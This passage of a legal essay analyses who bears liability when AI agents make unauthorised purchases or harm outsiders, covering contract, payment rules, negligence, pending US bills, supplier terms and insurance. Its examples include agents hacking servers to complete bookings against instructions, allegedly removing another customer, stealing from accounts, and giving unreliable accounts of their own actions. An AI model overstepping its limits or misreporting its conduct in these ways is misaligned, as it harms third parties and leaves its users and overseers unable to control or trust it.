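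The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to an AI agent because it relied on the programs being deterministic, so that a programmer who knew the rules knew what the program would do in a given situation. Suppose the furniture seller's prices also come from a language model, which sets the price of a chair at $37,500. The seller's engineer did not choose that price, and the developer's staff who trained the model did not know about the chair. If a court looks only for a human who knew about the mistake, it will usually find nobody, and the seller will keep the money. The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might need to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

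Mance's approach works regardless of how the software reaches its price, but it helps only when the mistake is obvious. The mistake with ether was easy to see because ether had a public market price. A piece of custom software or a consultant's report may not have one. The approach also does not help the company with 60 ordinary chairs.

### A chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) often comes up in discussions of AI agents, although the case did not involve a purchase by an agent. When Jake Moffatt was arranging travel after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could book at full fare and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada seemed to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission"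 and rejected it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone relies on.

The decision is weak authority on when an agent's purchase binds a company, because it concerned a statement to a customer and came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts. Still, the tribunal refused to treat a company's software as separate from the company, which fits well with the US rule and article 7.

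### When does a payment count as authorised?

A buyer who regrets a purchase may seek a refund from the bank instead of the seller. If the contract is valid, that refund does not cancel the debt, and the seller can still ask for its money.

In the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider. According to the lawyer Coyle, in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, consumers usually consent by a method such as a PIN or fingerprint. The payment is then authorised even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the order. UK rules also let people consent in advance to a series of payments, which suits an agent that acts without review. Coyle points out that the system assumes a human is exercising judgement when the payment is authorised. A consumer who consents in advance exercises that judgement before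 knowing what the agent will buy.

If a payment was unauthorised, the provider must refund it unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The provider must also prove that the authentication worked properly. But Coyle notes, citing a decision of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, that consumers who give someone unrestricted access to their card and PIN may have authorised what that person spends. An AI agent with saved card details and no spending limit is in much the same position as that person.

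Suppose Alice's assistant in IMDA's example ignores her instruction to check with her and buys a $200 theatre ticket. If her card's payment limit is $500, the assistant has permission to make the payment but no authority. Her bank sees a valid card and a payment within the limit. An article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent and the card are genuine, and the seller acted in good faith, but the user never meant to allow the purchase.

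Each party has a plausible argument. Alice never approved the ticket. The theatre received a valid order and reserved the seat, and the payment company saw nothing unusual. The company that provides the agent may claim that her settings allowed the purchase. The Mondaq article warns that each of them may hold only part of the evidence, and suggests agreeing in advance on who bears such losses. This is good advice for two companies with lawyers, but less useful to Alice, who will probably have to accept the provider's terms. IMDA's group expected that consumers might end up with most of the risk because they have little bargaining power.

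US law gives Alice little more help. Under the rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Alice would probably not be entitled to a refund whether the law treats her agent as a tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or like another person, in which case she gave that person her card.

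That conclusion is untested. CBA, a trade body for US retail banks, considers it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to payments made by agents. Its members have a stake in the answer because they would have to pay many of the refunds. But the underlying statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, dates from 1978, so it probably doesn't give a clear answer.

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so this limit also depends on whether the agent had authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for the wrong amount or for goods that never arrived, but those grounds don't cover goods that arrived as the agent ordered them.

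The type of payment also affects who is out of pocket during a dispute. Coyle explains that UK credit card companies commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, whereas someone who paid by bank transfer or debit card has already parted with the money. Under a separate scheme, UK payment firms reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer. If the fraudster tricks the agent instead, nobody has deceived the consumer directly, and Coyle fears that the rules might not cover the loss.

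Companies have less protection than consumers. The US rules on debit cards and bank transfers cover only consumers' accounts. The $50 limit can apply to business credit cards, but an organisation and its card company can agree on different terms if the company issues at least ten cards for the organisation's employees. The company in the $76,000 case would therefore do better to negotiate with the cloud provider than to ask its bank for a refund.

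### What the AI AGENT Act would change

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill would give consumers a right to use AI agents on large online platforms, and the platforms could not simply exclude other companies' agents. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

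The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would not settle whether an agent's purchase binds its user, or who should bear the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not appear to rewrite the payment rules either, as its official record does not list the Electronic Fund Transfer Act among the statutes it cites.

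The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would set standards for how agents treat their users. Under the draft, an agent must not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. No contract could waive these duties. The hotel booking might well violate these standards even if the user's instructions did not mention a price.

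A user would not necessarily get their money back after a violation. The draft relies on the FTC for enforcement and does not give users a right to sue. A provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a pattern, so a single bad booking might have no consequences for the provider. The draft also treats someone who runs an agent only for themselves as its provider. JertLinc, for example, might have been both the provider who owed these duties and the user who was owed them.

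Warner seems to have recognised that more rules would be needed. His draft would have the FTC set up a working group of government agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government when agents act because of fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Such harm would include some of the losses discussed here, but the draft does not specify who should pay for them.

The draft bill would have made no difference to the $76,000 overnight cost. It applies to consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and a company renting cloud machines for its own computing job is not a consumer.

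In early October 2026, S. 5051 was still before the Senate Commerce Committee, with no public sign of committee action. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills. This was probably a different bill, since his package also includes one on testing advanced models for security. In September, Warner told Reuters that Congress could pass only a set of safety protocols in the short term (*'I'm not a doomer'*). S. 5051 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

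## Who pays when outsiders are harmed, and what can be recovered from suppliers and insurers?

Outsiders harmed by an AI agent often have no contract with anyone involved, so they have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs other than breaches of contract. They usually have to prove that someone was careless. The business that pays them may then try to recover the money from its suppliers and insurers. Suppliers' standard terms usually leave the business with most of the loss, and insurance cover depends heavily on the type of policy.

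### Negligence and Alice's booking agent

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss that was not too remote. IMDA's working group applied these tests to a fictional case in which Alice's agent hacked into the servers of a cloud provider, Z, to book her into a class. The hack prolonged an outage at Z and exposed other people's documents, and some of those people then lost money to identity thieves.

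Alice's agent broke its instructions, because she had told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. But an outsider's claim does not depend on such a breach, and an agent can do a lot of damage while following its instructions. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to track competitors' prices, and the agent loads a small shop's website thousands of times a minute. The site goes down for a weekend and the shop loses $8,000 in sales. The shop has reason to complain even though the agent stayed within its authority.

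The group generally agreed that everyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might harm Z and the people whose documents it held. Singapore law also requires proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides. Company Y, which supplied Alice's agent, may have had no dealings with those people, and a duty to anyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. The group suggested that there might still be proximity because companies like Y intend people to use their products at scale and already have to fix security faults. Some members added that whoever controls an agent ought to have its potential victims in mind.

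On the standard of care, the group suggested that the developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed any remaining gaps. Company Y could have tested the agent for the same faults and given users a way to approve its actions. The browser tool's maker was less likely to be at fault because the tool had worked properly, but it might still be at fault if, for example, the agent had used a harmful website that the tool should have blocked.

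The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the agent to ask for permission every time she gave it a new task. She could also have watched it work, but if she had to stay up until midnight to do that, she would gain little by having an agent book the class for her.

US courts sometimes consider a defendant careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If an engineer could have slowed the retailer's agent for $100, and there was a 5 per cent chance of an $8,000 loss, the expected harm was $400 and the engineer should have slowed the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar argument for limiting an agent's authority and keeping the power to revoke it. It also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate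 safeguards. That case concerns break-ins, but a ruling could help define reasonable care.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The hack could have resulted from the model's training, Company Y's design, Alice's prompt or some combination. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. If that explanation is accurate, better instructions from her would probably have made no difference, but it may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. Some members of IMDA's group thought a claimant might never be able to identify the fault in a trained model, while others thought the courts could handle such cases.

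In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior points out that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A similar inference seems reasonable when a booking assistant breaks into a server. The inference is less obvious with the retailer's agent, because loading a web page is not wrong and the fault lies in how many times the agent did it.

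Alice's case is fairly plausible. Axios also reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A company may therefore still be liable when its agent does something bizarre that nobody could have predicted. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, even though nobody would have expected the explosion.

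One view in IMDA's group was that the same reasoning applies to a trading agent. The company that deploys it might not foresee the agent stealing from other users' accounts, but it would foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable kind of harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and argues that, after so many published incidents, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that a company should foresee.

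This argument depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. "Financial loss" covers almost anything an agent might do with money, but courts have sometimes chosen a narrower description. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of molten liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted, burning a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the worker's claim. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, so defendants can probably still argue for a narrower description.

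The trading example also obscures a difference in who is harmed. Bad trades lose money belonging to the company or its clients, while theft takes money from strangers. A company that foresees losses to its clients does not necessarily owe a duty to everyone else with an account. The argument is therefore stronger on remoteness than on duty.

IMDA's group thought it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation from booking a class. It discussed the counterargument that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, but concluded that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could name a defined type of harm. This seems right, because a general warning that something may go wrong doesn't tell Alice what precaution to take. A developer that has seen its own models break into other systems during tests would find it much harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

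An agent's unpredictability is a particularly poor excuse for familiar failures, such as repeated orders, deleted files and overloaded websites. But more capable agents may cause kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Under negligence law, the victim would then probably bear the loss, unless a legislature assigned it to someone else.

### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful in hiring, training and supervising them. This can apply even when the employee disobeys instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus despite his employer's express instructions, and the employer still had to pay for the damage. If Alice's agent had been an employee of a booking service, Z might have had a good claim against the service.

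This rule makes one person answer for another person's wrong, so it is hard to apply to software. In law, an AI agent is not a person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it has committed no wrong for the company to answer for.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The firm concludes that this counts against companies, since they cannot claim that the agent was acting for its own purposes. That is right for contracts, but in negligence, treating the agent as an instrument can help the company, because someone whose tool causes harm normally has to pay only if they were careless with it. The victim of a human clerk's mistake has to show that the clerk was careless, whereas the victim of an agent's mistake has to show that somebody who built, configured or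 supervised the agent was careless. A company that replaced its clerks with agents could therefore reduce its liability without reducing the harm it caused.

The gap is narrower in practice because the engineer who sets up the agent is usually an employee. If the retailer's engineer carelessly set no limit on the number of visits, the retailer is vicariously liable for that carelessness. The gap remains when every human involved took reasonable care. A court or legislature could close it by judging the agent's conduct as if an employee had done the same thing. That would be fairly easy when an agent deletes the wrong file, but harder when it loads a web page thousands of times a minute, because no employee could do that.

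In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company rather than its software, so the ruling doesn't establish that software can be a legal agent.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would avoid the argument about who was careless. Its supporters in IMDA's group thought victims would be compensated more quickly and companies would be encouraged to build better safeguards. The group considered having one designated company pay first, and also considered letting victims claim against any of several businesses in the chain.

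The existing rules fit AI agents poorly. Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a mine, landowners can be strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members of the group thought this was a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, US courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regarded AI as socially useful.

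A common objection to strict liability is that it reduces the user's reason to take care. If Company Y must always pay, Alice has less reason to tell her agent to ask for permission. How serious this problem is depends on who has to pay. Making the operator strictly liable would give the person who sets the agent's limits more reason to set them well. If the law made the developer liable instead, it could still reduce a user's compensation for their own losses when they had ignored a clear warning, or let the developer recover from the user a share of what it paid to outsiders.

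Some members also objected that strict liability would treat a developer that had invested in testing the same as one that had not. Both would be liable after an accident, but the careful developer should have fewer accidents. Suppose testing reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer saves an average of $40,000 a year and has a reason to spend up to that amount on testing. Under negligence, it has little financial reason to do more testing than a court would require.

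The worry about scope is harder to answer, because harm from an agent may spread a long way and a company that cannot estimate its exposure may decide not to use one. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability would obstruct the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk, and it proposes a registration system for agents to provide one. IMDA's group considered restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or limiting how far down the chain of victims it reached. Stopping at the first victim might compensate Z but not the people whose documents Z held, some of whom were probably less able than Z to bear the loss.

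### When the only loss is money

English courts generally refuse to compensate victims of negligence for purely financial loss, even if they can prove carelessness. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made from four more batches, because that loss did not result from physical damage to its property.

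An English court would probably treat the shop's $8,000 like the four batches, because the retailer's agent damaged nothing the shop owned. Z's lost income during the outage would face the same difficulty. The rule has exceptions, especially where a defendant has taken responsibility for the claimant's affairs, as a professional adviser may do for a client. The usual justification for the rule is that one careless act can cost a great many people money. But agents often cause losses of this type, so the rule could leave many of their victims without a claim in negligence.

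Singapore's law is more flexible. In *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), its Court of Appeal adopted a single test for a duty of care that applies to every type of loss. The claimant, a building contractor, accused the agency of undervaluing its work. It lost, partly because its contract with the building's owner provided for arbitration. Courts can therefore allow a claim for financial loss, but may reject it if the claimant could have protected themselves by contract.

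US states differ. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a large gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The shop might do better by arguing that the agent interfered with its server, a separate wrong called trespass to chattels. For that claim, California requires some damage to a computer or impairment of its functioning, and a weekend offline would be good evidence of that.

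The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. This would considerably ease the evidence problems that worried IMDA's group. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability through their own terms.

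The directive is much narrower in the types of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss is not grounds for a claim.

The directive would therefore not help Z or the shop, because they are businesses, and it probably would not help the victims of identity theft either. It would not cover PocketOS's database or the $76,000 cloud bill. Someone who lost family photographs when an agent erased a hard drive would have a better claim, if the agent went on the market after the directive's starting date. Most of the losses discussed here are outside the directive, although it will, as Axios says, make it easier for people to seek compensation for defective AI software.

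### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It would rule out an argument like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot.

Under AB 316, the retailer could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the shop's website to fail. A claimant must also still prove negligence, and AB 316 doesn't make purely financial loss recoverable, so its effect is modest.

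In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop operators or developers.

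The existing Act lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But Dickinson Wright explains that laws of this kind generally require intentional or knowing conduct. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

MeriTalk's description of the bill doesn't make clear whether the agent or its operator must be reckless. An agent's recklessness would be hard to define, because the word normally describes a person who knows about a risk and ignores it. Hawley's own explanation is more workable. He says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. By that standard, Alice would probably not be liable, because she had told her agent to ask first. The bill would not apply to the $76,000 night, because the agent did not hack anything.

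Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would cover more than hacking. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against AI companies, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The bill's text, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), has separate sections on developers and deployers (those who put AI systems to use) and covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. It also has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect the terms that AI suppliers offer their customers.

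None of these proposals would be easy to enact. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing on liability on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### What suppliers' contracts leave with the customer

If the retailer compensates the shop, whether it can recover the money from the developer of the agent's model will depend mainly on the contract between the retailer and the developer. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake.

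Other suppliers' terms also place responsibility on customers or users. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for "all Actions", which include those they direct Claude to take. xAI's enterprise terms make a customer responsible for "any and all actions taken by Customer or its Permitted Users" in its accounts. xAI could argue that this covers an agent's actions because the agent works with a user's login, although an agent is not obviously a permitted user. OpenAI's *Service terms* make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT solely responsible for how they configure them.

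These terms allocate costs only between the supplier and its customer. Company Y's terms also made Alice responsible for her agent's actions, but Z never agreed to them, so they would not ordinarily prevent Z from suing Company Y.

In its May 2025 agreement for business customers, for example, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but otherwise supplied them "as is". The customer had to judge whether the output suited its purpose. The retailer would therefore first have to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but a model that followed an instruction too literally might still match its documentation. OpenAI also accepted no liability for test versions of its services, which could matter to a company that tries new agent products early.

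If the retailer proved a breach, it could recover at most what it had paid OpenAI in the 12 months before the event. The cap did not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain promises to cover claims by others. The agreement also excluded lost profits and other indirect losses, with a few exceptions, such as when OpenAI broke its security commitments. Even then, the cap still applied.

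A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The site's *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary written by a language model, describes the same 12-month cap. Its *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes a similar cap in Anthropic's commercial terms and lists clauses of this type at 285 of 352 platforms, so such caps are not unique to AI companies.

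Suppose Company Y has to pay Z $500,000. Y has been its model supplier's customer for at least a year and proves that the supplier broke their contract.

| Monthly fees to the supplier | Most Y can recover | Left unrecovered | Share unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,400 | $497,600 | 99.5% |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | $476,000 | 95.2% |
| $20,000 | $240,000 | $260,000 | 52.0% |

In the $76,000 case, a company that paid its model supplier $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 from that supplier, leaving a loss of at least $70,000. If it had been a customer for only two months, it could recover at most $1,000. The $76,000 bill would not raise the cap, because the company owed that money to the cloud provider, not the model supplier.

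A business is in a worse position if its agent wastes money on the model itself. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, fees were generally non-refundable and the liability cap did not limit what the customer owed. If an agent got stuck in a loop and used $50,000 worth of the model, the business would owe the full amount. Customers also had to dispute an invoice within 30 days, so a business that reviewed its bills quarterly could easily miss the deadline.

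Suppliers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of claims by outsiders. OpenAI's main indemnity in the 2025 agreement covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property rights. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes Anthropic and its customers indemnifying each other against intellectual property claims. These indemnities help if a copyright owner sues, but not if a shop sues because an agent overloaded its website.

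The customer's promise in OpenAI's agreement was broader: it had to cover claims related to applications it had built with OpenAI's services, and the cap did not apply. Suppose Company Y had built Alice's agent with those services and paid OpenAI $24,000 over the previous year. If Z won $500,000 from Y, Y could recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI. But if Z won that amount from OpenAI instead, OpenAI could try to recover all of it from Y. OpenAI might fail if its own negligence had caused the loss, because courts often require clear wording before a company can pass on such a loss.

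Some terms cap liability at a fixed sum. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, which apply to sellers that supply it with product information, limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000. A seller that lost $8,000 through OpenAI's fault could have to bear $7,000 of the loss itself.

The law places some limits on such terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act in the UK and its counterpart in Singapore, a business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and many exclusions for other losses must be reasonable. Disclaimers can still pass much of the risk to the user, as IMDA's group feared, although a large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap.

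The company that sells the finished agent may be more willing to accept responsibility than the model's developer. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI providers' consumer terms in April 2026, points out that an agent provider can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model developer does not. The provider would then have to bear the liability that the developer does not accept, or insure against it.

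### Insurance

The company may be insured, but probably not for these losses. Commercial general liability insurance mainly covers outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs such as defamation. Standard US policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. The policy would therefore often not cover the shop's lost sales or a client's deleted database, even without an AI exclusion.

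Professional liability insurance is more promising, because it covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. Cyber insurance typically covers attacks and sometimes accidental system failures. Some cyber policies also reimburse cloud charges run up by criminals, so the agency that lost $14,000 through stolen keys might have been able to insure against that. JertLinc would have had more trouble getting this cover, because nobody had broken into the account.

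Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for defamation and similar claims. An agent that runs on a large language model probably falls within the definition of generative AI, which covers systems that generate text or code. Each insurer can choose whether to use the exclusions, so a company has to check its own policy.

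The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. This could matter more than Verisk's exclusions, because professional policies are the most likely to cover financial loss. Suppose Company Y has a professional policy that pays all but the first $25,000 of a claim. The policy would pay $475,000 of Z's $500,000 claim, but with Berkley's exclusion it would probably pay nothing.

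Other insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has offered cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers insurance for agents and has them tested against a standard. Insurers that inspect an agent before covering it can require spending limits and good records, which would partly answer the objection that protected users stop taking care.

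Whether a policy covers poor performance depends on how it defines the term. The agent in the $76,000 case stayed within its price limit all night, so an insurer could argue that it performed as the company configured it. A policy that covers only outsiders' claims would not pay, because the company would be claiming for its own cloud bill.

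## Can any responsibility rest on the agent itself?

JertLinc lost $6,500 on the DN42 scan and claimed a refund on the ground that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. This claim mixes up causing a loss, being at fault for it, and being able to pay for it or be punished. A four-year-old who leaves a tap running causes a flood but is not at fault and has no money. A bankrupt driver who runs a red light is at fault but cannot pay. An insurer pays for floods and crashes it did not cause.

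### Cause, fault and payment

An AI agent can cause a loss, but that does little to show that it is responsible. In the $76,000 case, the agent's plan led to the fortieth order, but the missing cumulative limit and the finance director's approval were also causes. A power cut can cause a loss too, and nobody holds it responsible.

We can judge that an agent's conduct fell short of what a competent assistant would do without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Blaming the agent seems to require more. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that AI systems lack the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability rests. Consciousness may not be necessary, since the law finds companies at fault and they are not conscious. But a company acts through people who can understand a rule and decide to break it. People disagree about whether a language model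 does anything comparable.

One common test of responsibility is whether someone can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. An agent will generate an explanation on request, but the PocketOS agent's confession showed why nobody should rely on it. Another test is whether it is right to resent or thank someone for what they did. People do resent agents, but this doesn't show that agents are responsible, because people also resent objects such as printers.

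An agent most clearly fails the test of payment. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants agents to become independent participants in the economy, but accepts that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine them. Switching an agent off or retraining its model counts as repair rather than punishment.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes neither the agent nor any human is at fault. He started with ordinary machines, which operators can control because a manual describes what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

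Matthias thought that machines which learn would break this arrangement. His argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
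3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
4. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing him to miss a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted this particular wait.

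The second premise needs some adjustment for current agents. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning after deployment, whereas the language model behind an agent usually stops learning before then. But some agents can rewrite their own notes and instructions, and even those that can't may plan the same job differently from one run to the next. The engineer in the $76,000 case could not have predicted exactly 40 orders.

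### Somebody chose to use it

The obvious reply to Matthias is that anyone who chooses to run a system they know to be unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not foresee the particular action. US law takes a similar approach to animals. As Mukherjee and Chang note, someone who keeps a domestic animal that they know to be abnormally dangerous is strictly liable for it, so the animal's unpredictability is no defence.

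Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He granted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he called this a different point. He also did not think statistics could settle who was responsible for an error, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best does not rule out errors.

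Even when nobody can predict a particular failure, the overall risk may be foreseeable, and that matters when judging whether someone should have taken it. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each night of ordering far too much computing time, and the nights are independent. Over 50 nights, the chance of at least one such order is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The engineer cannot tell which night it will happen, but has no good reason to be surprised when it does.

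The engineer could also have controlled the agent's total spending without predicting its plan. A $4,000 ceiling would have held whether the agent placed three orders or 300. Matthias's first premise is plausible, but control over the size of a loss may be enough to make someone responsible, even when nobody controls each step. In the $76,000 case, people had that control and did not use it.

If an engineer tests an agent, sets a sensible limit and still loses $4,000, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. But this happens without learning machines too. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm through no fault of his own. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. So there is still a gap in blame, but it predates learning machines, and someone still pays for the loss.

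The reply also depends on identifying the right person. An engineer whose manager insisted on using the agent did not choose the risk in the same way as the manager. Mukherjee and Chang mention "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled, and whoever last changed the settings can easily become one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias's gap is at least four problems. Besides the gap in culpability, they identify gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Active responsibility matters most for the overnight job. If the finance director thought the engineer would set a total, and the engineer thought the $3,000 estimate already was one, each could have prevented the loss but neither knew it was their job. A company can close this gap by naming the person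 who must set the total before the agent starts.

### Legal persons, deposits and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would make the agent itself answerable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. But in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

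Making an AI agent a legal person would have a precedent, because companies are already legal persons. A company can own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. If an agent could do the same, a victim would at least know whom to sue.

But a company can pay its debts only because people have put money into it or bought things from it. Suppose the finance director's company had made its agent a separate legal person with $10,000. The agent would have owed the cloud provider $76,000 but could have paid at most $10,000, so the provider would have lost at least $66,000 unless it had demanded a guarantee. Legal personality could therefore weaken accountability by protecting the humans from the agent's creditors.

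Xu hopes to solve the money problem with a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single organisation controls. Agents would have digital wallets, earn cryptocurrency and pay for their own computing. They would start with no assets to offer as collateral, but they could pledge their reputations instead. A public score would record how well each agent had performed in the past, and the score would fall if the agent defaulted.

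A damaged score may warn future customers, but it does not compensate the one who was harmed. The prospect of losing its score would probably not deter an agent either, because Xu accepts that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper. And since an agent could create a new identity whenever it started up, its owner might abandon a bad score and begin again, as people do more slowly with companies.

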